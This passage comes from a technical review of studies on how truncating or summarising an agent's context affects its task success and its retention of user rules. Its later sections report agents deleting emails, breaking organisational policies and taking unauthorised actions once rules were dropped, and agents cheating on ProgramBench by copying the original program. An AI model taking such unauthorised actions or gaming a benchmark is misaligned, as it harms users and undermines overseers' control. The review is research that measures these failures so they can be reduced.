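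Qwen also solved fewer tasks when the harness removed more of the history at each cut. On a subset of 25 tasks, it solved 61.3% when truncation removed 30% of the history and 50.7% when it removed 70%. The deeper cut cost less because the harness made it less often, but the runs took longer. When the threshold for cutting rose from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, Qwen solved more tasks with every method tested. Harnesses in everyday use often make deep cuts. Satish and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context, although Copilot replaces the old text with a summary.

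All these thresholds were far below the models' limits of about 65,000 to 102,000 tokens. The experiment therefore measures what an agent loses from truncation when its context window still has room, rather than when the window is full.

### When the window is full

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that did run out of room. They gave four models context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and compared several methods of shortening the context against a harness that stopped when the window was full. Every method kept the system prompt, the task and at least the last two turns word for word, and changed only the middle, without deleting it completely. The simplest method replaced bulky tool results in the middle with short stubs, which is milder than a head-and-tail cut because the agent keeps its reasoning and tool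 calls.

These are the percentages of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved:

| Model | 32,000 tokens, harness stops | 32,000 tokens, stubs | 128,000 tokens, harness stops | 128,000 tokens, stubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 43.0% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 51.4% | 59.8% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 12.6% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

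Shortening the middle helped a lot in the small window. Without it, an average of 78.7% of runs ended because the window was full, often while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. In the large window, only 8.7% ended this way, and shortening the middle helped little. A plain head-and-tail cut would presumably also prevent most of these failures, so it could be well worth using in a small window even if the agent performs worse than it would with a complete history.

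The stubs did not fully make up for the smaller window. With stubs in both cases, shrinking the window from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the largest Nemotron model's score by 13.8 percentage points and the other three models' scores by between 1.4 and 4.4. Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise. The largest model's drop is less likely to be noise, and it suggests that some of the missing tool results still mattered.

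One version of the harness saved the removed results and gave the agent a tool for retrieving them. The models hardly used it, averaging about one retrieval for every two tasks with the smallest window and fewer than one per hundred tasks with the largest. Their success rate was 0.36 points lower than with stubs alone, which is effectively no difference. The agents in the first experiment, by contrast, often recovered deleted text with their ordinary file-reading tools. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will use a separate archive, even if it rereads files. An agent may also reread the current file because the saved copy could be out of date.

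### Tasks where it is harder to look again

Coding is a favorable case for deletion because the project on disk records most of what the agent has done. Satish and colleagues also tested 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which include system administration and data processing. With Qwen, 11 of 12 ways of shortening the history lowered success by 5 to 13 percentage points. They suspect that these tasks depend more on earlier observations and actions, which an agent can't recover as easily as code. But they also set a much lower threshold for shortening, 3,000 tokens for Qwen instead of 15,000, and truncation made about nine cuts per run on shared solved tasks. More frequent cutting may therefore explain part of the greater damage.

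Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested a head-and-tail window in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it on a table. Their simplest rule, naive eviction, keeps the system prompt and the four most recent messages. Since the agent's actions alternate with descriptions of what happened, four messages cover about two steps. The experimenters ran Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, five times on each of 30 tasks:

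| What the agent received | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 (56.7%) |
| System prompt and last four messages | 33 (22.0%) |
| The same, with the plan kept permanently | 31 (20.7%) |
| The same, with occasional reminders of the plan | 37 (24.7%) |

The plan was a list of steps the agent wrote near the start, naming the objects and places involved. Keeping it did not help, and an average of 6.1 reminders per run brought only four more successes. An agent in this world also needs to know what it has already done. If it has opened six cupboards looking for a mug, the plan still includes finding the mug, but the last four messages cover only the latest one or two cupboards. The agent can open the others again, but it has no record of which ones it has already searched.

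Mehta and Datta also looked at how much the plan affected the model's internal state. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the messages that asked for and contained the plan, then compared the numerical vectors inside the model just before each action. For vectors $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$, the difference is

$$1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{h}_B),$$

which is zero when they point in the same direction. The average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. This could help explain why keeping the plan made so little difference later on. But the two histories also had different lengths, and the model's later messages could repeat parts of the plan in both. In a smaller test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time. The researchers warn that a fading effect is no reason to delete the plan.

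The drop from 56.7% to 22.0% is large, but it is weaker evidence than the coding results. The records of individual runs no longer exist, so Mehta and Datta could not calculate confidence intervals. They also don't say whether the task was in the system prompt or in a later message. If it was in a later message, naive eviction removed the goal. Losing the goal probably wasn't the main problem, because the permanent plan would have restored most of it but did not raise the success rate.

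A model has even less to look up in conversations with users. In *Context-Agent*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 405 conversations of 10 to 25 rounds in which users changed topic and refined their instructions before a final task that depended on the earlier discussion. GPT-4.1 met 86.0% of the requirements with the full history and 55.2% with only the last four rounds. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64.3% to 42.8%, GLM-4-Plus from 71.5% to 45.1% and Llama-3.1-70B from 65.1% to 44.0%.

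This experiment used a sliding window with no head, and the models had no tools. The conversations were also written to require the earlier rounds, so the losses are probably larger than in ordinary use. A head of one or two rounds would have restored little beyond the user's first request.

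## Measurements of cuts inside single tool results

The lines that a harness cuts from a new tool result never reach the model, so it can't have drawn conclusions from them, as it could have from an old turn that was later deleted. Researchers have measured how often such cuts happen, what they remove and how agents react, but they have mostly studied rules that keep only the beginning of a result.

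### A third of results cut in a nearly empty window

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) compares the full output of an agent's tools with the text the model received. The agent looks for the causes of faults that the researchers planted in running software. It reads Linux kernel traces, which are detailed records of what each process on a machine did, through tools that list processes and containers (isolated packages in which parts of an application run). The harness kept the first 6,000 characters of each result and dropped the rest.

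In 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, or 34%. The context window had plenty of room for them, since the longest prompt in any run was about 23,000 tokens, or 5.75% of the model's 400,000-token window. The harness applied the limit to each result no matter how full the window was, so a larger window would not have reduced the cuts.

The tools returned JSON, a format that stores data in named fields, and always wrote the fields in the same order, so the cuts repeatedly removed the same fields. In 742 calls with cut results, one list of containers reached the model 4.7% of the time, while a neighboring list in the same results reached it 99.3% of the time. All 3,827 cut results were also invalid JSON because the text stopped partway through.

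A size limit mostly affects tools that return lists. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results, the cut broke 50% of process listings and 43% of the outputs of the agent's own analyses, but only 1% of short summaries.

The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern as the missing fields. It scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on faults that started a new process during the trace, where the evidence was in the early list, but only between 0 and 24 on faults in containers that were already running, where the evidence was only in the late list. This doesn't prove that the cut caused the errors, because kernel traces may also contain less information about containers that were already running.

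### What changes when the harness keeps the end too

One trace came from a real deployment of 21 containers, in which the researchers had limited one service's access to the processor. The container listing was 33,370 characters long and had 118 records in its early list and 128 in its late list. Only the late list contained evidence about the slow service. The 6,000-character limit let through 30 early records and no late ones.

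To estimate what a head-and-tail cut would have kept, we assume that the two lists take up nearly all of the text and that the records within each list are about equally long. An early record then has about 200 characters and a late one about 76.

| Text kept | Early records (of 118) | Late records (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| First 6,000 characters (measured) | 30 | 0 |
| First 3,000 and last 3,000 (estimate) | About 15 | About 39 |
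| First 10,000 and last 10,000 (estimate) | About 50 | Nearly all |

With the same 6,000-character budget, keeping both ends would give the model about a 30% chance of receiving any particular late record, instead of none, but it would lose half of the early records it used to receive. The harness would still drop more than three quarters of all records, choose which to drop by position, and leave the JSON broken. If the tool had written a third list between the other two, the model would almost never receive records from it. Raising the budget to 20,000 characters, the smolagents limit shown in the last row, would help much more than dividing 6,000 characters differently.

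*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) compared such rules directly, but on a classifier rather than an agent. The classifier, Laya, reads a question, a list of possible answers and a text in one pass, and chooses an answer. It accepts up to 512 tokens, and its software normally drops the end of any longer text. Khan and T placed a short passage containing the evidence at seven positions in documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens.

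Laya chose correctly 28% of the time with only the beginning of the document, 32% with only the end and 34% with equal parts of both. When it read the whole document in overlapping pieces and gave its most confident answer, it scored 40%. Keeping both ends helped with passages near the ends but not with those in the middle. The differences are small partly because Laya was poor at using the evidence even when it was present. In a related test with 1,800-token documents, it answered 38.5% of questions correctly when the passage was fully visible.

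### Extra work before wrong answers

Sehgal and colleagues repaired their harness so that it cut only between whole records, but they added two new analysis tools at the same time. Any improvement could have come from the tools. To separate the two effects, they put the old cut back into the repaired harness and kept the model, tools and task the same.

The researchers used smaller traces for this experiment and scaled the limit down to match. The results below are for five recordings of faults that started a new process. The researchers ran the agent up to three times on each recording. All figures except the number of correct answers are medians per run.

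| Setting | Correct | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Findings per computation | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired harness | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Only the beginning kept | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | +5% |
| Same cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | +14% |
| Reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | −12% |

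The agent lost 40% of its tool results to the cut and still found the right process every time. The difference between 14 and 15 correct answers is noise. However, the agent made 28% more tool calls with the fields in their usual order and 43% more with the order reversed. It also ran about twice as many computations, yet recorded 11 findings per run either way.

The researchers had predicted in writing that reversing the order would move the faulty process from the part of the listing that the harness kept to the part it deleted, and so lower accuracy. The process did disappear from every listing the agent received, but the agent still named it in all 15 runs. It was the busiest process in the trace, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent made. The setting with reversed fields and no cut shows that the new order alone did not cause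 the extra work.

Sehgal and colleagues replaced their failed prediction with the rule that a cut causes errors only where the agent has no other way to find the answer, and that it causes extra work before it causes errors. This agrees with the experiments on deleted turns, in which agents often reread files and still solved the task. The rule also suggests that a head-and-tail cut in a test log is less harmful when the agent can reproduce the missing error by running that test again by itself. The cut is more harmful when the error does not recur, because the log was probably the only record of it.

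The controlled experiment supports the part of the rule about extra work but not the part about errors, because the faulty process was easy to find by other means. The deployment trace is a better test of the part about errors. The slow service was one of five similar containers, each with about 1.4% of kernel events, so it did not stand out. The agent named it in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of the five runs with the cut, each of which had between 10 and 14 broken results.

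This is what the rule predicts, but the sample is small. If the cut made no difference, all three successes would fall in the repaired group by chance about one time in eight. The three failures with the repaired harness had causes unrelated to missing data. Sehgal and colleagues consider the effect on accuracy an open question, and all their evidence comes from one harness, one model and one kind of task.

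### A second route can mislead

The rule also assumes that the second route is as reliable as the text the harness cut. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the second route was less reliable. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. PHREEQC writes a report of up to 846,800 characters, and an agent can also have it write selected values to a separate file, with more digits than the report gives.

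In one setting, the harness pasted the report into the tool result and applied a head-and-tail cut if it was longer than 100,000 characters. In another, the harness left the whole report in a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers. The agent could then read any part of the file.

With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually answered from the file they had defined themselves. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option, and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent dropped the last two digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about a tenth of its runs and almost never made this mistake.

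The researchers also stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run in both settings. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help, but telling them to answer from the report raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to about its level with pasted reports. With that instruction, all three GPT models answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value.

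GPT-5.2 therefore did better with a report that might have lost its middle than with access to the complete file. But the file lowered accuracy just as much when the report was short enough to paste whole, so this doesn't show that the head-and-tail cut was harmless. Still, the cut can't have hidden many answers, because when the three GPT models received pasted reports and their simulation had produced the correct value, that value reached them in 96% to 99% of cases, although sometimes from their own file. Saving long results to a file avoids the cut, but the agent then has to choose the right file to read.

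### What agents do after a cut

*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined what agents do after a truncation marker, using 600 published coding sessions with two open models and two harnesses. Markers appeared in only 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%), but 367 of the 600 sessions had at least one.

Cuts were much rarer here than in the fault-finding agent, partly because the limits were higher. SWE-agent, one of the two harnesses, by default cuts only results longer than 100,000 characters. Results were also short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens depending on the model and harness. Kumar and Pandey attribute this to tools designed to return a few lines of a file or the result of one test.

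In 468 cases, the marker came with advice, such as to narrow the search with a particular command. The agent's next action narrowed the query in 76.9% of these cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases with a bare marker. No agent repeated exactly the same command, and only one ended its session right after a marker with advice.

The advice probably helped, but nobody assigned the markers at random, so differences between the harnesses or the commands may explain part of the gap. With only 50 bare markers, their true rate could be from about 31% to 58%. The collection also leaves out sessions that reached the turn limit, so it would miss any agent that kept rereading a long log until it ran out of turns. Kumar and Pandey could not tell whether the narrower queries recovered the text the agents needed.

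Agents seem less likely to request the rest of a result than to make a new query. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied a program between coding agents and services such as issue trackers. The program shortens long responses to fit a size limit, and the agent can request the next part. Some tools often returned long responses. For example, 28% of the calls that fetched proposed code changes returned more than 8,000 tokens. Yet the researchers found no request for a second part in their session logs. The logs come from a single deployment, and the researchers acknowledge that no outside data confirm the finding.

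They also tested whether an item's position matters once it has survived the cut. Five models received a bug report and a list of file paths, and had to pick the file that needed changing. The researchers reordered the lists so that the correct file came first in at least 70% of them instead of 50%. Accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. If this holds for agents, an item's position in the remaining text matters much less than whether it survives the cut.

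However, the test was easier than an agent's work. The prompt said that the correct file was in the list and that the order was not a clue, whereas an agent with a shortened list has no guarantee that the file it needs is still there. More than half of the test's lists also had five paths or fewer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, found that newer models do look further, provided that the result contains a sign of missing records. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for a named person, but two reservations match the name. The agent can't undo the cancellation, so it should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied what the search returned and, across all 16 tasks, counted how often the agents acted without asking:

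| What the search returned | 36 earlier models, average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One match, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count of two, the three newest models opened the other record every time. The absence of follow-up requests in the logs that Petrova and colleagues examined may therefore be weak evidence about current models. But in the test by Zhao and colleagues, an agent could get the missing record with one short search. An agent that has lost 50,000 characters from a log has much more text to search and no exact count of what it needs.

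Without any sign that a second record existed, the newest models acted almost every time. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code, and the search returned only that customer. The two newest models they tested there changed the wrong person's account in about one conversation in five. They also examined the code of tools that limit how many results they return. Among those written for deployed agents, about two in five gave no sign that more results existed. These cuts kept only the first results, but a head-and-tail cut without a marker would leave an agent just as unaware of the gap.

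### What a marker leaves unknown

A marker shows the agent that text is missing, but not whether the agent needs that text. Khan and T tested a similar warning, a flag that Laya's software sets whenever it has shortened a text. They compared the flag with what had happened to the passage containing the evidence.

The flag caught every case in which the software had removed the passage, because the software can't remove a passage without shortening the text. But the passage was missing in only 33.3% of the 5,310 flagged requests. In nearly all the others, Laya had received it in full.

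The 33.3% figure reflects the experiment's design and is not an estimate for ordinary use. Every document had 1,800 tokens, which was too long for three of the four window sizes tested, so the software flagged every request at those sizes. The researchers also chose where to put the passages, and the percentage would have been lower if they had put more of them near the beginning, which Laya always received.

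For an agent's tool results, the chance that a marker signals an important loss depends on two things. Let $q$ be the share of cut results that contained a line the agent needs, and let $f$ be the fraction of the text that the harness kept. If the needed line is equally likely to be anywhere in the result, then

$$P(\text{needed line missing} \mid \text{marker}) = q\,(1-f).$$

Live-SWE-agent would keep about 83 lines at each end of the 1,000-line test log from earlier, so $f$ is about 0.17. If every such log contains one line the agent needs, the cut removes a needed line from 83% of logs. If only one log in five contains such a line, the figure is about 17%. The marker would look the same in both cases. A count of missing characters helps the agent estimate $f$ but not $q$.

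Laya's confidence also didn't indicate when the passage was missing. It gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.57 whether or not it had received the passage. A version trained on long documents was more confident overall, and gave its answer at least 90% probability in 59% of the requests where the passage was missing. About 65% of those confident answers were wrong. Laya receives no marker in its input, so these results don't show how confident an agent would be after reading one.

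Khan and T recommend rereading flagged text with a larger window or another method. An agent can do something similar by running a narrower command, but each check takes a turn. If one log in five contains a needed line, an agent that follows up every marker will make about five checks for each one that recovers something it needs.

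## Studies of which user instructions survive shortening

Most studies of lost instructions have tested summaries rather than head-and-tail cuts. A summary may omit a rule from the opening message that a head-and-tail window would keep word for word, or keep a rule from the middle that the window would drop, so we can't use these studies to estimate how many instructions a head-and-tail window loses. They do show which kinds of instruction summaries tend to omit and how agents behave without them. Agents should behave similarly with a head-and-tail window, because the instruction is missing from the prompt either way.

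### Stable scores on long tasks

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran four models from early 2026 on tasks long enough to need repeated summaries. They used one harness, OpenCode, and a few tasks from each of three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it gets a program it can run but not read, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model.

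The harness summarized the history when it reached a threshold, which the researchers varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 summaries per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. Yet GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. Its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion for any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely reached the threshold, so its results provide little evidence of how summaries affect scores.

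The researchers also compared five ways of shortening the history at the lowest threshold:

| Method | What the harness does | PaperBench scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | The agent's own model writes a summary that replaces the history | 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Pruning of tool results | Replaces old results with a placeholder, and still summarizes at the threshold | Close to self-summary for all models |
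| Copy on disk | Writes a summary, but also saves the full history to a file that the agent can read | About 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex; little change for the other two |
| Removal of reasoning | Deletes reasoning older than ten turns before summarizing | 0.43 for GPT-5.4; no drop for the other two |
| Smaller summarizer | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and 0.18 for GPT-5.3-Codex; no clear change for Claude Opus 4.6 |

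No method clearly beat self-summary on any benchmark, and on ProgramBench the choice of method made no significant difference. Each PaperBench score comes from only about six runs, two for each of three papers, so some of the drops may be noise. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when it also had a full copy of its history, which is hard to explain. The scores also leave out runs that ended without a valid submission.

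Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the design of the benchmarks, which they call compaction-friendly because the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its work in files. If the agent loses rules about how to do the task, it can't recover them from its files, but it can often score well without following them.

### Rules that disappear over many summaries

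The researchers could check this on ProgramBench because its first message includes three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program's code or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original program. The harness did not resend this message after a summary, so the agent still had the rules only if the summary repeated them. The instructions for writing the summary called for constraints that should persist. Even so, on average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

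The models differed widely:

| Model | Average number of rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each summary contained each rule. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with its judgments. In most of the disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than measured.

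Because each summary draws on the previous one, the losses build up, and we can estimate how fast from the averages. About 69% of the rules were still there after the first summary and 36% after the tenth. If each of the nine summaries in between kept the same share $r$ of the remaining rules, then

$$0.69 \times r^{9} = 0.36,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.93$. The first summary therefore lost nearly a third of the rules, and each later one lost about 7% of what was left. This is only a rough estimate, because the mix of models changes along the way. Claude Opus 4.6 needed fewer summaries per run, so most of the later ones come from the GPT models, which lose more rules at every stage.

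A head-and-tail window that included the first message would have kept all three rules, however many times the conversation was cut. This is a clear advantage over repeated summaries for rules the user states at the start.

### Which instructions real users lose

Users often add instructions later, so Salle and colleagues also examined real coding sessions from SWE-chat. They sampled 44 sessions in which Claude Code had summarized its history at least once. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had given before a summary and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary contained each one.

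The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between stages, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which tell the agent what not to change. The ban on the billing module in the gift-card session would count as a scope exclusion.

A second model judged the same summaries more strictly and put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. Feature requirements were still lost least often, and process instructions and scope exclusions were still lost much more often than average. Some of these groups are small. The 35.9% loss for process instructions, for example, is 14 of 39, so the difference between process instructions and scope exclusions is not meaningful.

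Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what is needed to continue the work, which includes the specification of an unfinished feature but not a ban. A head-and-tail window would lose both kinds of instruction if they were in the middle. For a ban given midway, a single summary is the better choice because it has nearly a two-in-three chance of keeping the ban, while the window has none.

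### Greater losses in assembled transcripts

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much greater losses, with only 17% of side constraints surviving shortening. They define a side constraint as an instruction that stays in force and governs how the agent works without changing the goal of the task, such as a rule that the user must see every email before the agent sends it.

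The researchers wrote 15 such rules and added each to the first user message of 50 transcripts from each of three sources. Most transcripts were about 100,000 tokens long. They assembled each chat transcript from an average of 128 separate conversations on similar topics, and each tool-using agent transcript from about seven. The research transcripts were continuous, with a single user request at the start.

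They compared a general prompt for writing summaries, from Anthropic's documentation, with one from the coding agent Pi that has a heading for constraints and preferences. The table gives the percentage of rules that survived:

| Method | Agent sessions | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Deleting less useful tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
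| Summary by Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% matches the plain average of these 24 figures. That average includes two methods that write no summary. One of them, a sliding window, could not have kept a rule from the first message. Without these two, the average is about 23%. The range from 0% to 98% is more informative than either average because it shows how much the result depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of transcript.

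Several differences could explain why Salle and colleagues found that 81% of constraints survived. Their total includes feature requirements, most of which don't meet the definition of a side constraint. Their sessions were real, whereas the chats in this experiment jumped between many conversations, so a summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. The summaries here were also extremely short. The open models typically reduced 100,000 tokens to between 350 and 860, and they kept far more rules from shorter transcripts. The best methods kept about 90% of the rules from 10,000 tokens of agent history.

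Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, using transcripts of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No tested method kept more than 28.6% of them. The sliding window kept 17.5%, even though the issue came long before the tail it retained, because some agents had repeated the constraints while they worked. A head-and-tail window would have kept all 126, since the issue was the opening request.

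### How position changes the comparison

The researchers moved the rule to different places in the transcript, which is the most useful part of their experiment for comparing summaries with head-and-tail windows. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt on agent sessions. The last column follows from the window's definition rather than from measurement.

| Where the user gave the rule | Rules in the summary, 100,000-token transcript | Rules in the summary, 50,000-token transcript | Head-and-tail window |
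|---|---|---|---|
| First user message | 36% | 59% | Keeps it |
| Middle user message | 57% | 70% | Drops it |
| Last user message | 80% | 81% | Keeps it if the tail reaches back far enough |

The summaries kept recent rules best and old ones worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the request for a summary comes at the end of the transcript. Halving the transcript brings an early rule much closer to that request but hardly moves a late one, and retention improved more for early rules. The head-and-tail window is most reliable for rules in the opening, which summaries lose most often, so a harness that kept the opening word for word and summarized the rest would avoid the largest loss in the table.

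The agent sessions in the last row had about 120 turns, of which only nine were user messages, separated by long series of tool calls. A window of the last five turns therefore often left out even the user's latest instruction, which it usually included in chats.

Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive shortening. When they introduced a rule as an important constraint, gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt kept it 22.0% of the time instead of 9.1%. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions. With a head-and-tail window, repeating a rule would help for a while, but calling it important would make no difference.

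### What agents do without the rule

An agent that has lost a rule may still happen to follow it. Wang and colleagues tested how often an agent would break a lost rule by recreating an incident that a user reported in February 2026. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." When the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue.

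The agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterward. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary dropped the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%). The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they probably aren't fully independent.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more models but on shorter, simpler sessions. Each began with a policy, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that the policy did not allow, such as emailing a document outside the company. A program checked the agent's final tool call but did not execute it. There were nine tasks, with three repetitions for each model, and the table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent broke the policy:

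| Model | No policy given | Policy in the full history | Policy given, then history summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Three language models voted on whether the policy was still in the summaries of 81 sessions. The agents never broke the policy in the 18 sessions where the vote found it in the summary, and broke it in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand, and the agent broke the policy 60% of the time when it was left out and never when it was put back.

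Summarizing raised violations of an organization's own rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only six. Models have already learned in training to refuse requests that break the general safety rules. Most instructions that users give in a coding session are more like the spending limit, since training would not teach a model to leave a particular billing module alone.

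Chen then exchanged summaries between models. With summaries written by GLM-5.1, all three agents tested broke the policy in 7% to 13% of sessions. With summaries written by DeepSeek, the rate was 93% when DeepSeek was the agent and 33% when Claude was. Chen concluded that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not on the agent, but in these results both mattered.

These rates come from summaries with a tight word limit. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the policy fell from 88% to 23%. The transcripts were also short. Even the one Chen used to test the effect of length had only 5,900 tokens, which most agents could handle without a summary.

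Of these researchers, only Chen tested a head-and-tail cut directly. Agents broke the policy in 38% of sessions when the harness kept only recent messages, in 26% when it wrote a summary, and in none when it kept both the oldest and most recent messages. But the policy was always in the oldest turn, so the head always included it. If the user had given the policy midway, the head-and-tail cut would have removed it too, and 38% would be a better estimate of how often agents would break it.

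Chen also tried AutoGen's sliding window, and DeepSeek broke the policy in all 20 runs.

### Removing the rules on purpose

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote the summaries themselves instead of using a summarizer, keeping the task and its progress but omitting what the agent was not allowed to do. In one task, the agent prepares to return a faulty online service to an earlier version. The summary included the goal and the version to restore, but not the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

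The researchers ran five models through simulated workplace tasks and counted a violation only if an unauthorized action took effect in the simulation. The first experiment covered six kinds of task, with 300 runs in each combination:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column are inevitable because the agent had no way to break the rules. The second column shows the effect of removing the rules. Urgency had a smaller effect. With the rules removed and a forbidden action available, the violation rate was 49.3% under normal conditions and 60.7% when the prompt pressed the agent to finish.

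In ten further kinds of task, agents violated the rules in 62% of runs when the rules were missing and in none when they were present. The researchers then tested four of these tasks with a summary that kept the rules. Agents violated them in 0% of runs, the same as with the full history, compared with 87% when the summary left the rules out. This suggests that the missing rules caused the violations, not the shortening itself.

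The 87% figure needs some caution because the four tasks were those with the highest violation rates among the ten, and two of the three versions reuse runs from the earlier experiments. In a task that involved granting people access to a system, agents without the rules violated them in only 20% of runs. Violation rates across the ten tasks also varied by model, from 30% to 92%. The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so their results show what can happen when rules are lost but not how often that occurs.

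### How often a lost rule matters

A lost rule does harm only if the agent reaches a point where the rule applies. Ying and Chen made sure the agent reached such a point. Salle and colleagues found milder consequences in the real sessions. Of 48 constraints missing from a summary, 24 never became relevant again. The agent violated seven of the other 24 (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 constraints (19%) that the summary kept and that became relevant again. The difference could easily be chance.

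The ProgramBench result is similarly uncertain. In the main text, Salle and colleagues caution that cheating began before the first summary, so the loss of the rules could not explain how it started. Their appendix shows that this is true of Claude Opus 4.6 but not of the GPT models. Ten of Claude's 12 cheating runs broke a rule before any summary, usually within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps, compared with one of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of ten for GPT-5.3-Codex.

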